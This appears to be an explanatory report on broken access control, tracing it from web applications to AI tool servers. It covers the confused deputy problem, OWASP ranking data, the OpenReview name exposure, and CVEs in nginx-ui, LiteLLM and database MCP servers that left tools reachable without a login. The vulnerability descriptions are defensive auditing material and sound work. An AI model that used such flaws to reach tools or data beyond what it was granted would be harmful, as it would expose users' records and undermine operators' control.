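# Broken access control on the web and the auditing of tool access in AI products

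## Access checks and where they sit in an AI product

Broken access control is a software fault that lets people read or do things they have no right to. For example, a customer might open another customer's invoice, or an ordinary user might reach the function that deletes accounts. The fault ranks first on the 2025 list of web application risks from OWASP, a non-profit whose lists many developers use. Products built on language models now do much of what web applications do, such as looking up orders, sending emails, searching company documents and changing account settings at someone's request. Auditors of these products want to know whether the access checks that web applications often lack are missing there too, and where to look for them.

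### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for instance by demanding a password. Authorization decides whether the caller, meaning the person, program or agent on whose authority the request is made, may perform a particular action on a particular resource. These are different checks, though they are easy to confuse because most systems perform one right after the other. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers, points out that signed-in users are often not allowed to do everything the system can technically do, and that visitors who have not signed in may still be allowed to use some things, such as the login page.

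*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding broken access control in source code, represents authorization as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when caller u may act on resource r. Every application has its own version of this relation. An access check is the code that enforces it before an action takes effect, and a correct check allows exactly the requests for which the relation holds.

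One example is an invoice page that requires a login. When a logged-in user asks for an invoice by number, the code fetches it from the database and the page displays it. The code never checks that the invoice belongs to the user's account, so anyone with a login can read any invoice in the system. The fix is to add that condition to the database query. An auditor has to know what the company intended before calling this code faulty, because the same code would be correct in a company where invoices are shared documents.

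The page also requires users to log in, which a hurried reader might mistake for the authorization check. In MITRE's CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, *CWE-862* covers software that performs no authorization check when someone tries to use a resource, and *CWE-863* covers software that performs one incorrectly.

The invoice page lacks object-level authorization, a check that the caller may act on the specific record requested. Function-level authorization is coarser, checking only whether the caller's role may use a function at all, such as deleting accounts. A customer who requests a stranger's invoice passes the function-level check, since customers may view invoices, but should fail the object-level check. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* goes through OWASP's list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, and object-level failure is first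 on that list. Long random invoice numbers would make the page harder to abuse, but OWASP advises against relying on them alone, because someone who guesses a number correctly should still be denied access to the invoice.

### Complete mediation

The invoice page breaks a rule from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that the rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as much as in normal running. They also said designers should be suspicious of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the caller's authority may have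 changed since.

A related principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule grants it. People quickly notice a mistake in a rule that grants access, because it usually shuts out someone who should get in. A mistake in a rule that forbids access lets in someone who should stay out, and it can go unnoticed for years because normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access. Testing also misses such a mistake if the tester tries the invoice page only with their own invoices. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that departs from one deserves a careful look but may be fine.

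### A shop-support assistant

The example in this section is an invented support assistant for an online shop. People type questions into a chat window and a language model answers them, sometimes by making a tool call, a structured request that software carries out. The assistant's users are visitors who are not logged in, customers, staff and administrators.

| Part of the assistant | Number | Contents |
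|---|---|---|
| Tools that take a record identifier | 8 | Show an order; show an invoice; cancel an order; change a delivery address; start a return; issue a refund; read a support ticket; add a note to a ticket |
| Tools that take no identifier | 4 | Search the catalogue; list delivery options; list the caller's own orders; open a new ticket |
| Document sources | 2 | Public help articles; an archive of past support conversations, each belonging to one customer |
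| Settings | 6 | System prompt; enabled tools; tool server keys; account roles; sources open to search; log retention |

Any of the 8 tools in the first row could have the same flaw as the invoice page. All 12 tools run on one tool server, a program that offers tools to AI applications and carries out the calls. It signs in to the shop's order database with a service account that can read and change every order. An access matrix sets out which callers may use which of the 20 items, but two rules are enough for now: customers may see only their own orders, and only administrators may change settings.

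### One request, hop by hop

Suppose a customer, Ana, asks where one of her orders is. Her question sets off five hops before the database returns anything.

| Hop | Identity that reaches the receiving side | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser to the shop's application | Ana's | Her login session |
| Application to model | The application's; Ana appears only as text, if at all | The application's key for the model service |
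| Model back to application | Nobody's: the output is a tool name and some arguments | None |
| Application to tool server | Ana's, the application's or nobody's, depending on the set-up | A token, a shared key or nothing |
| Tool server to order database | The tool server's | The service account |

Ana's identity is established at the first hop but can be lost by the third. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, a study of tool servers, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) warn that no one can rely on a language model to preserve or forward a user's identity. Adding an argument for the customer's name to the order tool would not help, because the model would fill it in from text that the customer may have typed. The application has to send the user's identity to the tool server in a credential that does not pass through the model.

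Many products make this connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In their July 2026 release announcement, its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application, here the shop's. It handles users' authorization decisions, enforces security policy, and creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. The server offers the tools and may run on the same machine or across the network.

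The full conversation stays with the host by design, and a server receives only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it also means the shop's tool server has no way to tell from the conversation that Ana is the one asking.

A server may not receive a credential at all, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Products that use it over HTTP rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. The client sends an access token with every request, and the server must confirm that the token is meant for it. A server running locally as a subprocess of the host takes its credentials from its environment instead. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a local server is inside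 the same trust boundary as the host, while a remote server has the access-control duties of an ordinary web application.

A valid token is not enough either. Tokens carry scopes, such as permission to read files, which typically name a kind of operation rather than a particular record. The July 2026 version of the protocol also puts the tool's name in a request header so that a gateway in front of the server can use it for routing and function-level access checks. But the two standard headers hold only the method and the tool name, not the order number, so somebody still has to compare the order with Ana's account.

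That version removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs to keep data between calls issues a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. This creates the same access-control problem as the invoice number on the invoice page. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity and advises them to tie each handle to the authenticated user.

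At the last hop, the shop's database receives a request from the service account with nothing that identifies Ana. Delegated authorization can avoid this, because a token obtained that way can stand for one user's account. Of the 119 remote servers that Zhou and colleagues could test from end to end, 81 used it to obtain access to an outside service. Huang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that backends generally authorize on the tool server's identity alone. The delegated token must be separate from the client's own token, which a tool server must not pass on to the backend under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). The shop therefore has two sound options. Its tool server can obtain a credential that reaches only Ana's orders, or it can keep the service account and check ownership itself.

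According to Huang and colleagues, tool servers follow one of three patterns. Some check nothing. Many obtain authorization once, store the result and reuse it for later callers. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered check. A smaller number tie authorization to the caller and request it again for each new caller.

### The confused deputy

The danger in the shop's service account is called the confused deputy problem, after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story, which Hardy called nearly true. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file.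 The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. He also pointed out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone else later added the licence. To find the error, an auditor would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

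The shop's tool server is in the compiler's position. It has its own authority, the service account, and it takes the name of a record from the caller. If it fetches whatever order number arrives, Ana can read a stranger's order without breaking into anything. Hardy's own remedy was a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so that a caller could never name something without also having authority over it. Few products work that way. (MCP's documents use "confused deputy" mostly in a narrower sense, for servers that obtain access to an outside service without the user's proper consent.)

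### Three places for a check

Tool calls are the obvious place to check access. The tool server, or code directly in front of it, can use the caller's identity and the record's identifier together to decide whether to allow the call.

Retrieval, the fetching of documents or records to place in the model's input, needs its own access check. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant may search the archive of past conversations, probably with the application's access rights rather than the customer's. The check has to happen before the retrieved text enters the input. Once the input contains another customer's complaint, the model can quote or paraphrase it, and no later check on tool calls will catch that.

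Administrative functions change how the product works, and they include all 6 of the assistant's settings. They are usually ordinary web routes with no model involved, and they mostly need function-level checks. They are easy to neglect because few people use them, but an outsider who could edit account roles would then pass every other check.

### Why an instruction or a refusal is not a check

The shop could use the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation, to tell the assistant to show customers only their own orders. The model might follow this instruction nearly always, but the instruction would still not be an access check.

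An access check takes an authenticated caller and a resource and determines whether the action happens. The system prompt is text that the model processes along with the rest of its input, including whatever the caller typed. If the application writes in that prompt that the user is Ana, other text in the input may contradict it. An instruction in the system prompt makes a wrong tool call less likely but doesn't block one that the model makes anyway. OWASP's standard is that software must validate permissions on every request, because an attacker needs only one way in.

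Some requests never go through the model, so the shop's system prompt does not affect them. Several agents, scripts and applications often share a tool server, as Huang and colleagues observe, and a remote server may accept calls from any client that can reach it. OWASP tells web developers never to let a check in the client decide access, since users can get around it. For the same reason, a tool server should not rely on the calling model to behave well. A role check coded into the host is a real access check, but it covers only the calls that pass through that host.

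An ownership check in code gives the same answer for the same caller and the same record, so a reviewer can read it, find a bug and fix it for everybody. Nobody can do that with a model's tendency to refuse, although a model that refuses 999 improper requests in 1,000 could sometimes do better than a badly written check. When the assistant declines to show Ana a stranger's order, an auditor learns about the model but not about the tool server, which might have returned the order if the call had reached it.

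## What the web security record shows about missing checks

Broken access control rose from fifth place to first in the 2021 edition of OWASP's list and stayed there in 2025. An auditor needs to know what OWASP counted before taking the ranking as a reason to expect missing checks in the shop's assistant.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

OWASP collects data from companies that test software and from companies that run bug bounties, schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Each contributor reports how many applications it tested in a year and how many had each type of weakness in the CWE catalogue. For the latest edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), contributors sent data on over 2.8 million applications and 589 weakness types. OWASP sorted 248 types into ten categories. Broken access control has 40, the most OWASP allows in one category,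 and OWASP reports that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of them.

Eight of the ten categories come from this data. Practitioners choose the other two in a survey, because years can pass before testers can look for a new weakness at scale. For each type of weakness, OWASP also averages the severity scores of published CVEs to estimate how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage follows. It attaches these averages to the test data, so a missing check on refunds gets the same score as a missing check on something trivial.

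*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with OWASP's introduction, reproduces the scores behind several categories.

| Rank in 2025 | Category | Average incidence | Exploit score | Impact score | Occurrences | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | 3.74% | 7.04 | 3.84 | 1,839,701 | 32,654 |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | 3.00% | 7.96 | 3.97 | 719,084 | 1,375 |
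| 4 | Cryptographic failures | 3.80% | 7.23 | 3.90 | 1,665,348 | 2,185 |

OWASP's score table lists 3.74% for broken access control, while its introduction lists 3.73%. Cryptographic failures have a higher incidence and higher exploitability and impact scores than broken access control, yet they rank three places lower. Broken access control leads the table in occurrences and CVEs, but CVE counts can't determine the order either, since injection has more than 62,000 and ranks fifth. OWASP's introduction gives no formula for turning these numbers into a ranking, and it calls the list "data-informed, but not blindly data-driven." First place therefore seems to depend partly on the compilers' judgement.

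The 3.73% is also easy to misread. *A00:2021*, OWASP's introduction to the previous edition, defines incidence as the share of the applications a contributor tested that had a given weakness type, and occurrences as the number of applications in which testers found the category's weaknesses. If OWASP counted each application only once per category, 1.84 million occurrences would mean that about 66% of the 2.8 million applications had the flaw. That is far from 3.73%, so an application with three of the 40 types must count three times.

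Dividing 1.84 million by 40 gives about 46,000 applications per weakness type. Contributors tested an average of about 43% of applications, or 1.2 million, for each type, and 46,000 is 3.8% of that, which fits the published average. That average is therefore best read as the chance that a tested application has a given type of weakness in the category. The share with at least one of the 40 types is almost certainly higher, but the published totals do not show by how much.

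### The claim that every application has the flaw

OWASP's page on broken access control opens by stating that testers found some form of the flaw in 100% of the applications they tested. ThreatCluster's *#1 category on the OWASP Top 10* reproduces the sentence. Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* repeated the 100% figure next to the 3.73% and called it "truly astounding."

In *Broken Access Control*, Tanner (2026) traced the 100% figure to OWASP's score table, where it is listed as maximum coverage. Coverage is the share of applications that a contributor tested for a weakness, whether or not it found one. The maximum is the figure for the contributor that tested the largest share, and average coverage was 42.93%. The highest incidence in the category was 20.15%. Tanner was writing for StackHawk, which sells tests for this flaw and would have had more to gain from repeating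 the 100% figure.

The 2021 edition worded the finding correctly. *A01:2021* reports that 94% of applications were "tested for some form of broken access control", and its table lists maximum coverage as 94.55%. Others later misreported the figure. Synopsys' *OWASP Top 10* (2023), for example, attributed to OWASP the claim that 94% of applications had the flaw. OWASP appears to have made the same mistake about its own data in 2025.

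The occurrence count also rules out the 100% figure. Even if no application had more than one type of weakness, 1.84 million occurrences could cover only about two-thirds of the applications in the dataset. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because OWASP says its results are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and automated scanners are poor at finding these flaws. A thorough enough tester might find a broken check in nearly every application, but that is a guess, and an auditor shouldn't present it to a client as a measurement.

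OWASP's 2021 and 2025 editions also don't show a trend. Occurrences rose almost sixfold, from 318,487 to 1,839,701, but the dataset grew by nearly as much, from over 500,000 applications to over 2.8 million, and the category expanded from 34 weakness types to 40. Average incidence barely changed, from 3.81% to 3.74%. Even that comparison is not very reliable, because only three of the twelve contributors OWASP named in 2021 (Contrast Security, Probely and Veracode) are on the 2025 list.

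Both datasets include bug-bounty findings, but the contributors changed here too, with HackerOne supplying data for 2021 and Bugcrowd for 2025. OWASP merges their findings with those of the testing companies, so the totals can't be used to tell whether bounty hunters are reporting more missing checks than before.

### One faulty tool or eight

OWASP counts how many applications have a weakness, regardless of whether an application has four instances of it or 4,000. The shop's assistant has eight tools that take a record identifier. If the shop checks ownership in every tool except the refund tool, it adds one application to OWASP's count for missing authorization. A second shop with the same tools and no ownership checks would also add one.

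The 2021 OWASP Top 10 counts the applications that have a flaw rather than every instance of it. Automated tools report every instance they find, sometimes thousands in one application, while people testing by hand usually stop after three or four and recommend a fix for the whole application. Adding up all the findings would let the tools' output outweigh the testers' broader and more accurate work. *A00:2021* adds that an attacker needs only one instance, so whether a flaw is isolated or systemic makes no difference when ranking risks.

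An audit is much more likely to find the problem in the second shop than in the first. In the second shop, testing any one of the 8 tools reveals it. In the first, a tester who picks three tools at random has a 3 in 8 chance of including the refund tool, so the tester will probably miss the problem and report that the checks work. OWASP's data don't show which kind of shop is more common.

There are hints that uneven access checks are a familiar problem. *A01:2021* lists missing access controls on API requests to create, change or delete data as a common failure. Tanner gives the example of an application that stops unauthorized users from reading a user record but not from deleting it. Neither source reports how often this happens.

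### What else the category contains

Only some of the 40 weakness types in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* describe the invoice page's fault. The list includes missing authorization, incorrect authorization and the confused deputy. But it also includes path traversal, where a manipulated file name leads out of the permitted directory, and cross-site request forgery, where another website causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended. Insecure temporary files and sensitive information in source code comments are also on the list. MITRE notes that some entries are very general and says it will work with OWASP to improve the selection.

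One addition to the broken access control category in 2025 was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chooses. It had its own place on the 2021 list because of the survey. A product could have this flaw even if every customer could open only their own invoices. The category leaves out a failure that is closer to the invoice example, in which a customer editing their profile can also change their account's role. The missing check there concerns a single field, and OWASP files that weakness under data integrity.

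OWASP's separate list for APIs, last revised in 2023, is a better guide to what an auditor of tool calls should look for than its web list, because it separates faults that the web list combines. Object-level authorization is first, authorization for individual fields is third, function-level authorization is fifth, and server-side request forgery is seventh. The list ranks risks, so a fault's high place on it does not show how many of an application's endpoints have that fault.

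### Missing checks among published vulnerabilities

MITRE bases its ranking of software weaknesses on published vulnerabilities instead of test results. The latest edition, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (MITRE, 2025), came out in December 2025 and draws on 39,080 CVE records. The ranking combines the number of CVEs for each weakness with their average severity (MITRE, 2026).

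| Weakness | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 9 | 4 |
| Incorrect authorization | 18 | 17 |
| Improper access control | Not ranked | 19 |
| Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key | 30 | 24 |

The last row most closely matches the invoice page, where the invoice number is the key. Missing authorization rose five places to fourth but is still well behind the leader, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in other people's browsers. According to Agilicus' *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities*, missing authorization scored 13.28 and cross-site scripting scored 60.38.

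Some of the movement in the rankings may come from a change in method. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that earlier editions converted every CVE to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, while the 2025 edition used the original classifications. The organizations that publish CVEs also classified 67% of them themselves, up from 53% the year before. The rise of missing authorization is therefore weak evidence that developers are forgetting more checks.

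Evidence about actual attacks is mixed. MITRE reports how many of the CVEs behind each weakness are in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Missing authorization had none, incorrect authorization had four, and missing authentication for a critical function had 11. But OWASP cites an older report by the testing company Veracode in which access control was one of the less prevalent risks but one of the more common in security incidents.

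One likely reason for the difference is that CVEs mostly cover software that many organizations install. A missing check in one company's own website usually gets no CVE, even if someone exploits it. The same would be true of a missing check in the shop's assistant if its developers wrote the tools themselves, so a search of the CVE register would reveal little about the assistant.

### Why frameworks help less with authorization

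As broken access control rose on OWASP's list, authentication failures fell from second place to seventh in 2021 and were seventh again in 2025. OWASP said in 2025, much as it had in 2021, that wider use of standard authentication frameworks appears to be reducing these failures. It gives no before-and-after figures, and a category can also fall in the ranking because others rise or because OWASP regroups the weaknesses. The 2025 data still included over a million occurrences of authentication failures.

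The explanation is plausible all the same, because logging in works much the same way everywhere. A shop and a hospital can use the same library to store passwords and manage sessions, and both benefit when its maintainers fix a bug. But the shop lets customers see their own orders, while the hospital may let nurses see the patients on their ward. A library can enforce either rule, but someone has to write it first, because the right rule depends on what the organization wants.

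Some rules also depend on what has already happened. The shop might allow a refund only after the returned goods arrive, so it should refuse a customer's request before then and accept the same request afterward. Tanner points out that testers easily miss these failures because no single request looks wrong.

Frameworks can still handle part of access control. OWASP advises developers to deny access by default and to reuse one access-control mechanism throughout the application. If a developer adds a function for deleting accounts and forgets to write a rule for it, nobody can use it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. Denying by default works well for function-level authorization.

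Denying access by default does less for object-level authorization. On the invoice page, a rule already allows customers to view invoices, so the default never applies and nobody notices that the ownership check is missing. To add that check, a developer has to know which part of the database links an invoice to its owner and apply the check wherever the code fetches an invoice. If frameworks have improved authorization at all, they have probably improved object-level checks the least.

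### The OpenReview exposure

Many AI conferences use the website OpenReview for peer review. Authors and reviewers usually do not learn one another's names, and the site must hide those names from some people while letting conference organizers see them. On 27 November 2025, one of the site's functions turned out to reveal the hidden names.

The flaw was in a profile search that could return the people who held a particular role on a paper. ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, had learned that the search could expose authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers). According to the log in OpenReview's statement, which Atoms reproduces, an ICLR organizer reported the problem at 10:09 that morning and OpenReview acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour.

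That was too late to keep the names secret. People had already used the flaw to collect identities in bulk, and ICLR later said that a malicious user released them midway through the discussion period for authors and reviewers. On the evening of 28 November, OpenReview finished restoring earlier versions of ICLR's reviews, and 90 minutes later ICLR had reassigned its area chairs. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* (2025) described an exposure across many AI conferences. ACL, which runs conferences on language technology, threatened to reject the papers of anyone who used or shared the names and to ban those people for several years.

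OpenReview's reviews were anonymous, so it must have had a rule about who could see reviewers' names, and its ordinary pages must generally have followed it. But its search function revealed the names. OWASP counts each application with the flaw once, so its data would not distinguish OpenReview from a site with no checks at all.

A standard framework would have had trouble supplying the missing rule. The secret was which paper a researcher was reviewing, not that the researcher had a profile, and who may know a reviewer's assignment depends on each person's role in a particular conference. Atoms interprets the flaw as a function for privileged users that was open to the whole internet, which would make it a function-level failure. But if OpenReview meant profile search to be public, only searches by role needed the extra check. An auditor would have to ask OpenReview which it intended before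 writing the test.

The flawed function also only read data, and it was a search rather than a page that displays one numbered record. A tester who looked for other people's papers by changing the numbers in web addresses could have gone through the whole site without trying the search. The shop's assistant can search the archive of past support conversations, and that search needs testing even if all 8 tools that take a record identifier are sound.

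## Whether AI tool servers show the same gaps

If AI products have the same access control gaps as websites, some of them should check access on most routes but omit the check on a few, as OpenReview did with its profile search. A tool server with no checks is weaker evidence, because its developers may have built it as a demonstration or for one person's laptop, with no access rule to enforce. The published evidence includes both kinds of server, and the larger surveys don't always distinguish between them.

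### The nginx-ui flaw

nginx-ui is an open-source program for managing nginx, a widely used web server, from a browser. Its developers recently added MCP support, so an administrator can ask an AI assistant to set up a new site instead of writing the configuration by hand.

The MCP connection used two endpoints. A client listened for responses at one and sent its tool calls to the other. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33032 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the listening endpoint checked the caller's network address and required a login, while the endpoint for tool calls checked only the address. The list of permitted addresses was empty by default, and the program treated an empty list as "allow all", so anyone who could reach nginx-ui over the network could use its tools without logging in.

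Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, counted 12 tools behind the unprotected endpoint. Five read information, and seven make changes such as restarting nginx or rewriting its configuration. This endpoint and the one that required a login passed requests to the same code, and the login check was the only difference in their protection.

The maintainers fixed the flaw by adding the existing login check to the second endpoint, a change of 27 characters. They also wrote a test that empties the address list, sends each endpoint a request without a login and checks that both reject it. Pluto points out that this test would have caught the original mistake. The advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *nginx-ui's Unauthenticated MCP Endpoint Allows Remote Nginx Takeover*, also suggests that an unset address list should deny everyone, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would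 require.

The CVE record classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, not as missing authorization. The endpoint didn't check who was calling, so it couldn't decide what the caller was allowed to do. In the code that Pluto published, the repaired route requires a login but doesn't distinguish users who may read a configuration from users who may rewrite it. That distinction may be unnecessary if every nginx-ui user is an administrator, which an auditor would need to confirm.

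Accounts of the fix disagree about dates and versions. Pluto and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* both say the repaired version came out a day after Pluto's report, but Pluto's own timeline puts the report on 4 March 2026 and the release on 15 March. Pluto read the source code and concluded that version 2.3.4 contains the fix, whereas NVD lists everything up to 2.3.5 as affected. CSA Singapore's government alert, *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI*, also lists versions before 2.3.6 as affected. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, noted the conflict and advised people to install 2.3.6. An auditor who only looks up the version number could therefore find 2.3.4 described as either fixed or vulnerable, but the maintainers' test would show which is correct.

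Attackers have reportedly used the flaw. The security company Recorded Future included it among 31 high-impact vulnerabilities exploited in March 2026, and another company, VulnCheck, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 April. Neither Pluto nor Rapid7 says how many victims there were. Pluto used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 2,600 copies of nginx-ui on the public internet. It identified them by the program's icon, which doesn't show whether a copy has the flaw or whether its owner has installed the fix.

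### Other products with uneven checks

Pluto reports variations of this flaw in several MCP servers. Some require a login at only one of the two endpoints, and some have address lists that admit everyone by default. In others, the documentation describes a security setting that the code never reads, or the server advertises OAuth scopes but doesn't enforce them. Pluto doesn't name these servers or say how many it examined, so its list is useful for deciding what to look for but is little help in estimating how common these flaws are.

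Its explanation is that developers who add MCP to an existing application expose its most powerful functions through new endpoints, and can easily forget to protect one. They also tend to think of the listening endpoint as the connection that needs protection. This resembles Hardy's account of the Tymshare compiler, in which the original code was sound until someone gave the surrounding program a new power.

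LiteLLM, a gateway program through which a company's applications can call models from many providers, had a different fault. It checked callers' keys, but the check was flawed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) reports that versions before 1.84.0 could let a request through to the tools after the caller's key failed the check at the MCP endpoint. The program could fall back on another login method, which replaced the failed result with an empty user record. Searching the code for endpoints without a key check would not have found this fault.

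Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reported that hundreds of LiteLLM installations on the internet were open to this attack. In a scan of roughly 3,000 installations, 9.6% had the separate problem of accepting the default master key or requiring no authentication. Because all the installations ran the same program, the difference lay in how their operators had set it up, and reading LiteLLM's source code would not have revealed which companies were exposed.

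Checks can be uneven even within one tool call. The tool server for Apache Doris, a database system, verified the user's login, assigned a clearance level and validated the query. But it did not validate the database name, one of the call's five inputs, and a caller could use that input to run unauthorized commands. Akamai found this flaw while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-assisted tool. It also found that anyone who could reach the servers for Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service could use their tools. The flaw in Alibaba's server is in retrieval, because its tool searches an index of descriptions of database tables. Alibaba declined to fix it. Akamai doesn't estimate how many flaws its tool would miss, so finding three flawed products out of about 300 doesn't establish a failure rate of 1%.

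Developers have described similar problems in their own bug reports. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts such reports into types, including inconsistently enforced access control. One example is a discussion about a server called basic-memory, where some paths to a tool had no access check.

These cases show that the web's uneven access checks also occur in AI products. They can't establish how common the problem is, because people publish the flaws they find but rarely report the products they found to be sound.

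### Tool servers with no authentication

Zhou and colleagues searched for remote tool servers with Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script sent each address the message an MCP client uses to open a connection, and 7,973 replied as a live tool server should. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found that all but one were tool servers.

| What the server required | Servers | Share |
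|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers to learn what they exposed. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to contain anything sensitive. The paper doesn't give the size of the selection, so readers can't use it to estimate how many of the 3,233 servers are dangerous.

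One of them was a customer-records server that a company had meant for internal use. It had no authentication, so anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported it and obtained a CVE, which is unusual for a fault in one organization's own service.

This case also shows how a product can be uneven even when its tool server has no checks. The company's staff probably had to log in to see the same records in a browser. If so, the company had protected one route to its data and left another open. Zhou and colleagues examined only the tool servers, so the 40.55% can't be divided into products with no rule and products that enforced their rule elsewhere.

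The percentage is also a share of endpoints, not operators. The researchers merged two candidates only if they had the same address and port. When they later reviewed 1,118 OAuth servers by hand, they removed 387 as redundant, for example because one deployment ran several copies. If the open servers include a similar share of copies, a few operators could strongly affect the result. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where the shop might well keep its own.

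The protocol's history may explain some of the open servers. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. A revision in March 2025 introduced OAuth, and another in June 2025 required servers to confirm that a token was meant for them. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the newer rules. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that many developers did only what was needed to make a connection work and left security for later. That is plausible, but they don't test it by comparing older servers with newer ones.

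### The 119 servers with OAuth flaws

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers protected OAuth logins, and all 119 they tested had at least one flaw. The way they arrived at those 119 makes the result sound worse than it is.

The researchers started with the 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that let new clients register automatically, since registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. They then removed the 387 redundant servers, 32 that required no authentication after all, 7 that behaved abnormally and 573 that they couldn't test. This left 119, about 5% of the OAuth servers. Among the servers they couldn't test, 316 had strict company access controls, so the selection probably excluded many of the better-protected servers.

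The researchers then looked for nine types of flaw and confirmed 325 instances by hand. The most common, found on 114 of the 119 servers, was that automatic registration accepted any address as the place to send the result of a login. An outsider who persuaded a user to approve a misleading login request could then take over that user's access. The researchers had chosen these servers because they offered automatic registration. More than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers didn't advertise that feature, and a server without it can't have the most common flaw. Zhou and colleagues apply their percentages only to the 119.

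Most of these flaws also concern how a caller obtains a token. The shop could fix all nine types and still let Ana use a valid token to open a stranger's order. The researchers did not test for this, and could hardly have done so on other people's servers, because they took care not to read or change real users' data.

The 32 excluded servers had a fault closer to the one on the invoice page. Each advertised an OAuth login but let callers in without it, so the means of checking was in place but the server didn't use it.

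### Caller identity confusion

Huang and colleagues examined source code instead of live services. They collected 6,137 tool servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from two public datasets and wrote a program, MCPAuthChecker, to analyze them. It finds where a tool call enters the server's code and follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. If a path has no authorization check, the program flags the tool. If a path has a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server and makes test calls to see whether they succeed.

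The shop can illustrate the three authorization patterns. Suppose a staff member connects the tool server to an outside company that pays refunds.

- **No authorization:** the server pays a refund whenever a call arrives, no matter who made it.
- **Stored authorization:** the staff member approves the connection once. The server keeps that approval and uses it for every later call, including one from Ana.
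- **Authorization tied to the caller:** the server recognizes that Ana is a new caller and doesn't let her use the staff member's approval.

Huang and colleagues use the term "caller identity confusion" for the fault in the stored pattern, where the server holds a genuine authorization but doesn't check that the person using it is the person who obtained it. Nobody has to steal a password, because the server sends the refund company valid credentials. This is much like Hardy's confused deputy, except that the misused authority can belong to another user as well as to the program itself.

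They judged 2,846 of the 6,137 servers insecure, or 46.4%. Adding up the categories in their results gives a breakdown.

| Label | Servers | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,279 | Tools that never check authorization |
| Cached | 242 | Tools that reuse an authorization from an earlier check |
| Runtime | 1,639 | Tools that check while running, but rely on stored state or on partial checks |

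Huang and colleagues describe stored authorization as more common than no authorization, yet only 242 servers have the cached label. Their description can be right only if most of the servers in the runtime row also depend on stored state. That row is the most relevant to uneven checks because the paper explains that runtime checks may apply to some tool calls and not others. But the row also includes servers that check every call against an authorization left in memory, so its total of 1,639 can't serve as a count of either group.

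The rows add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than the number of insecure servers, so some servers must be in more than one row. Between 157 and 314 servers have more than one label, depending on how many have all three. The labels describe tools, so these servers presumably have tools that fail in different ways. Some of them probably check one tool and not another, but the totals don't show which labels occur together.

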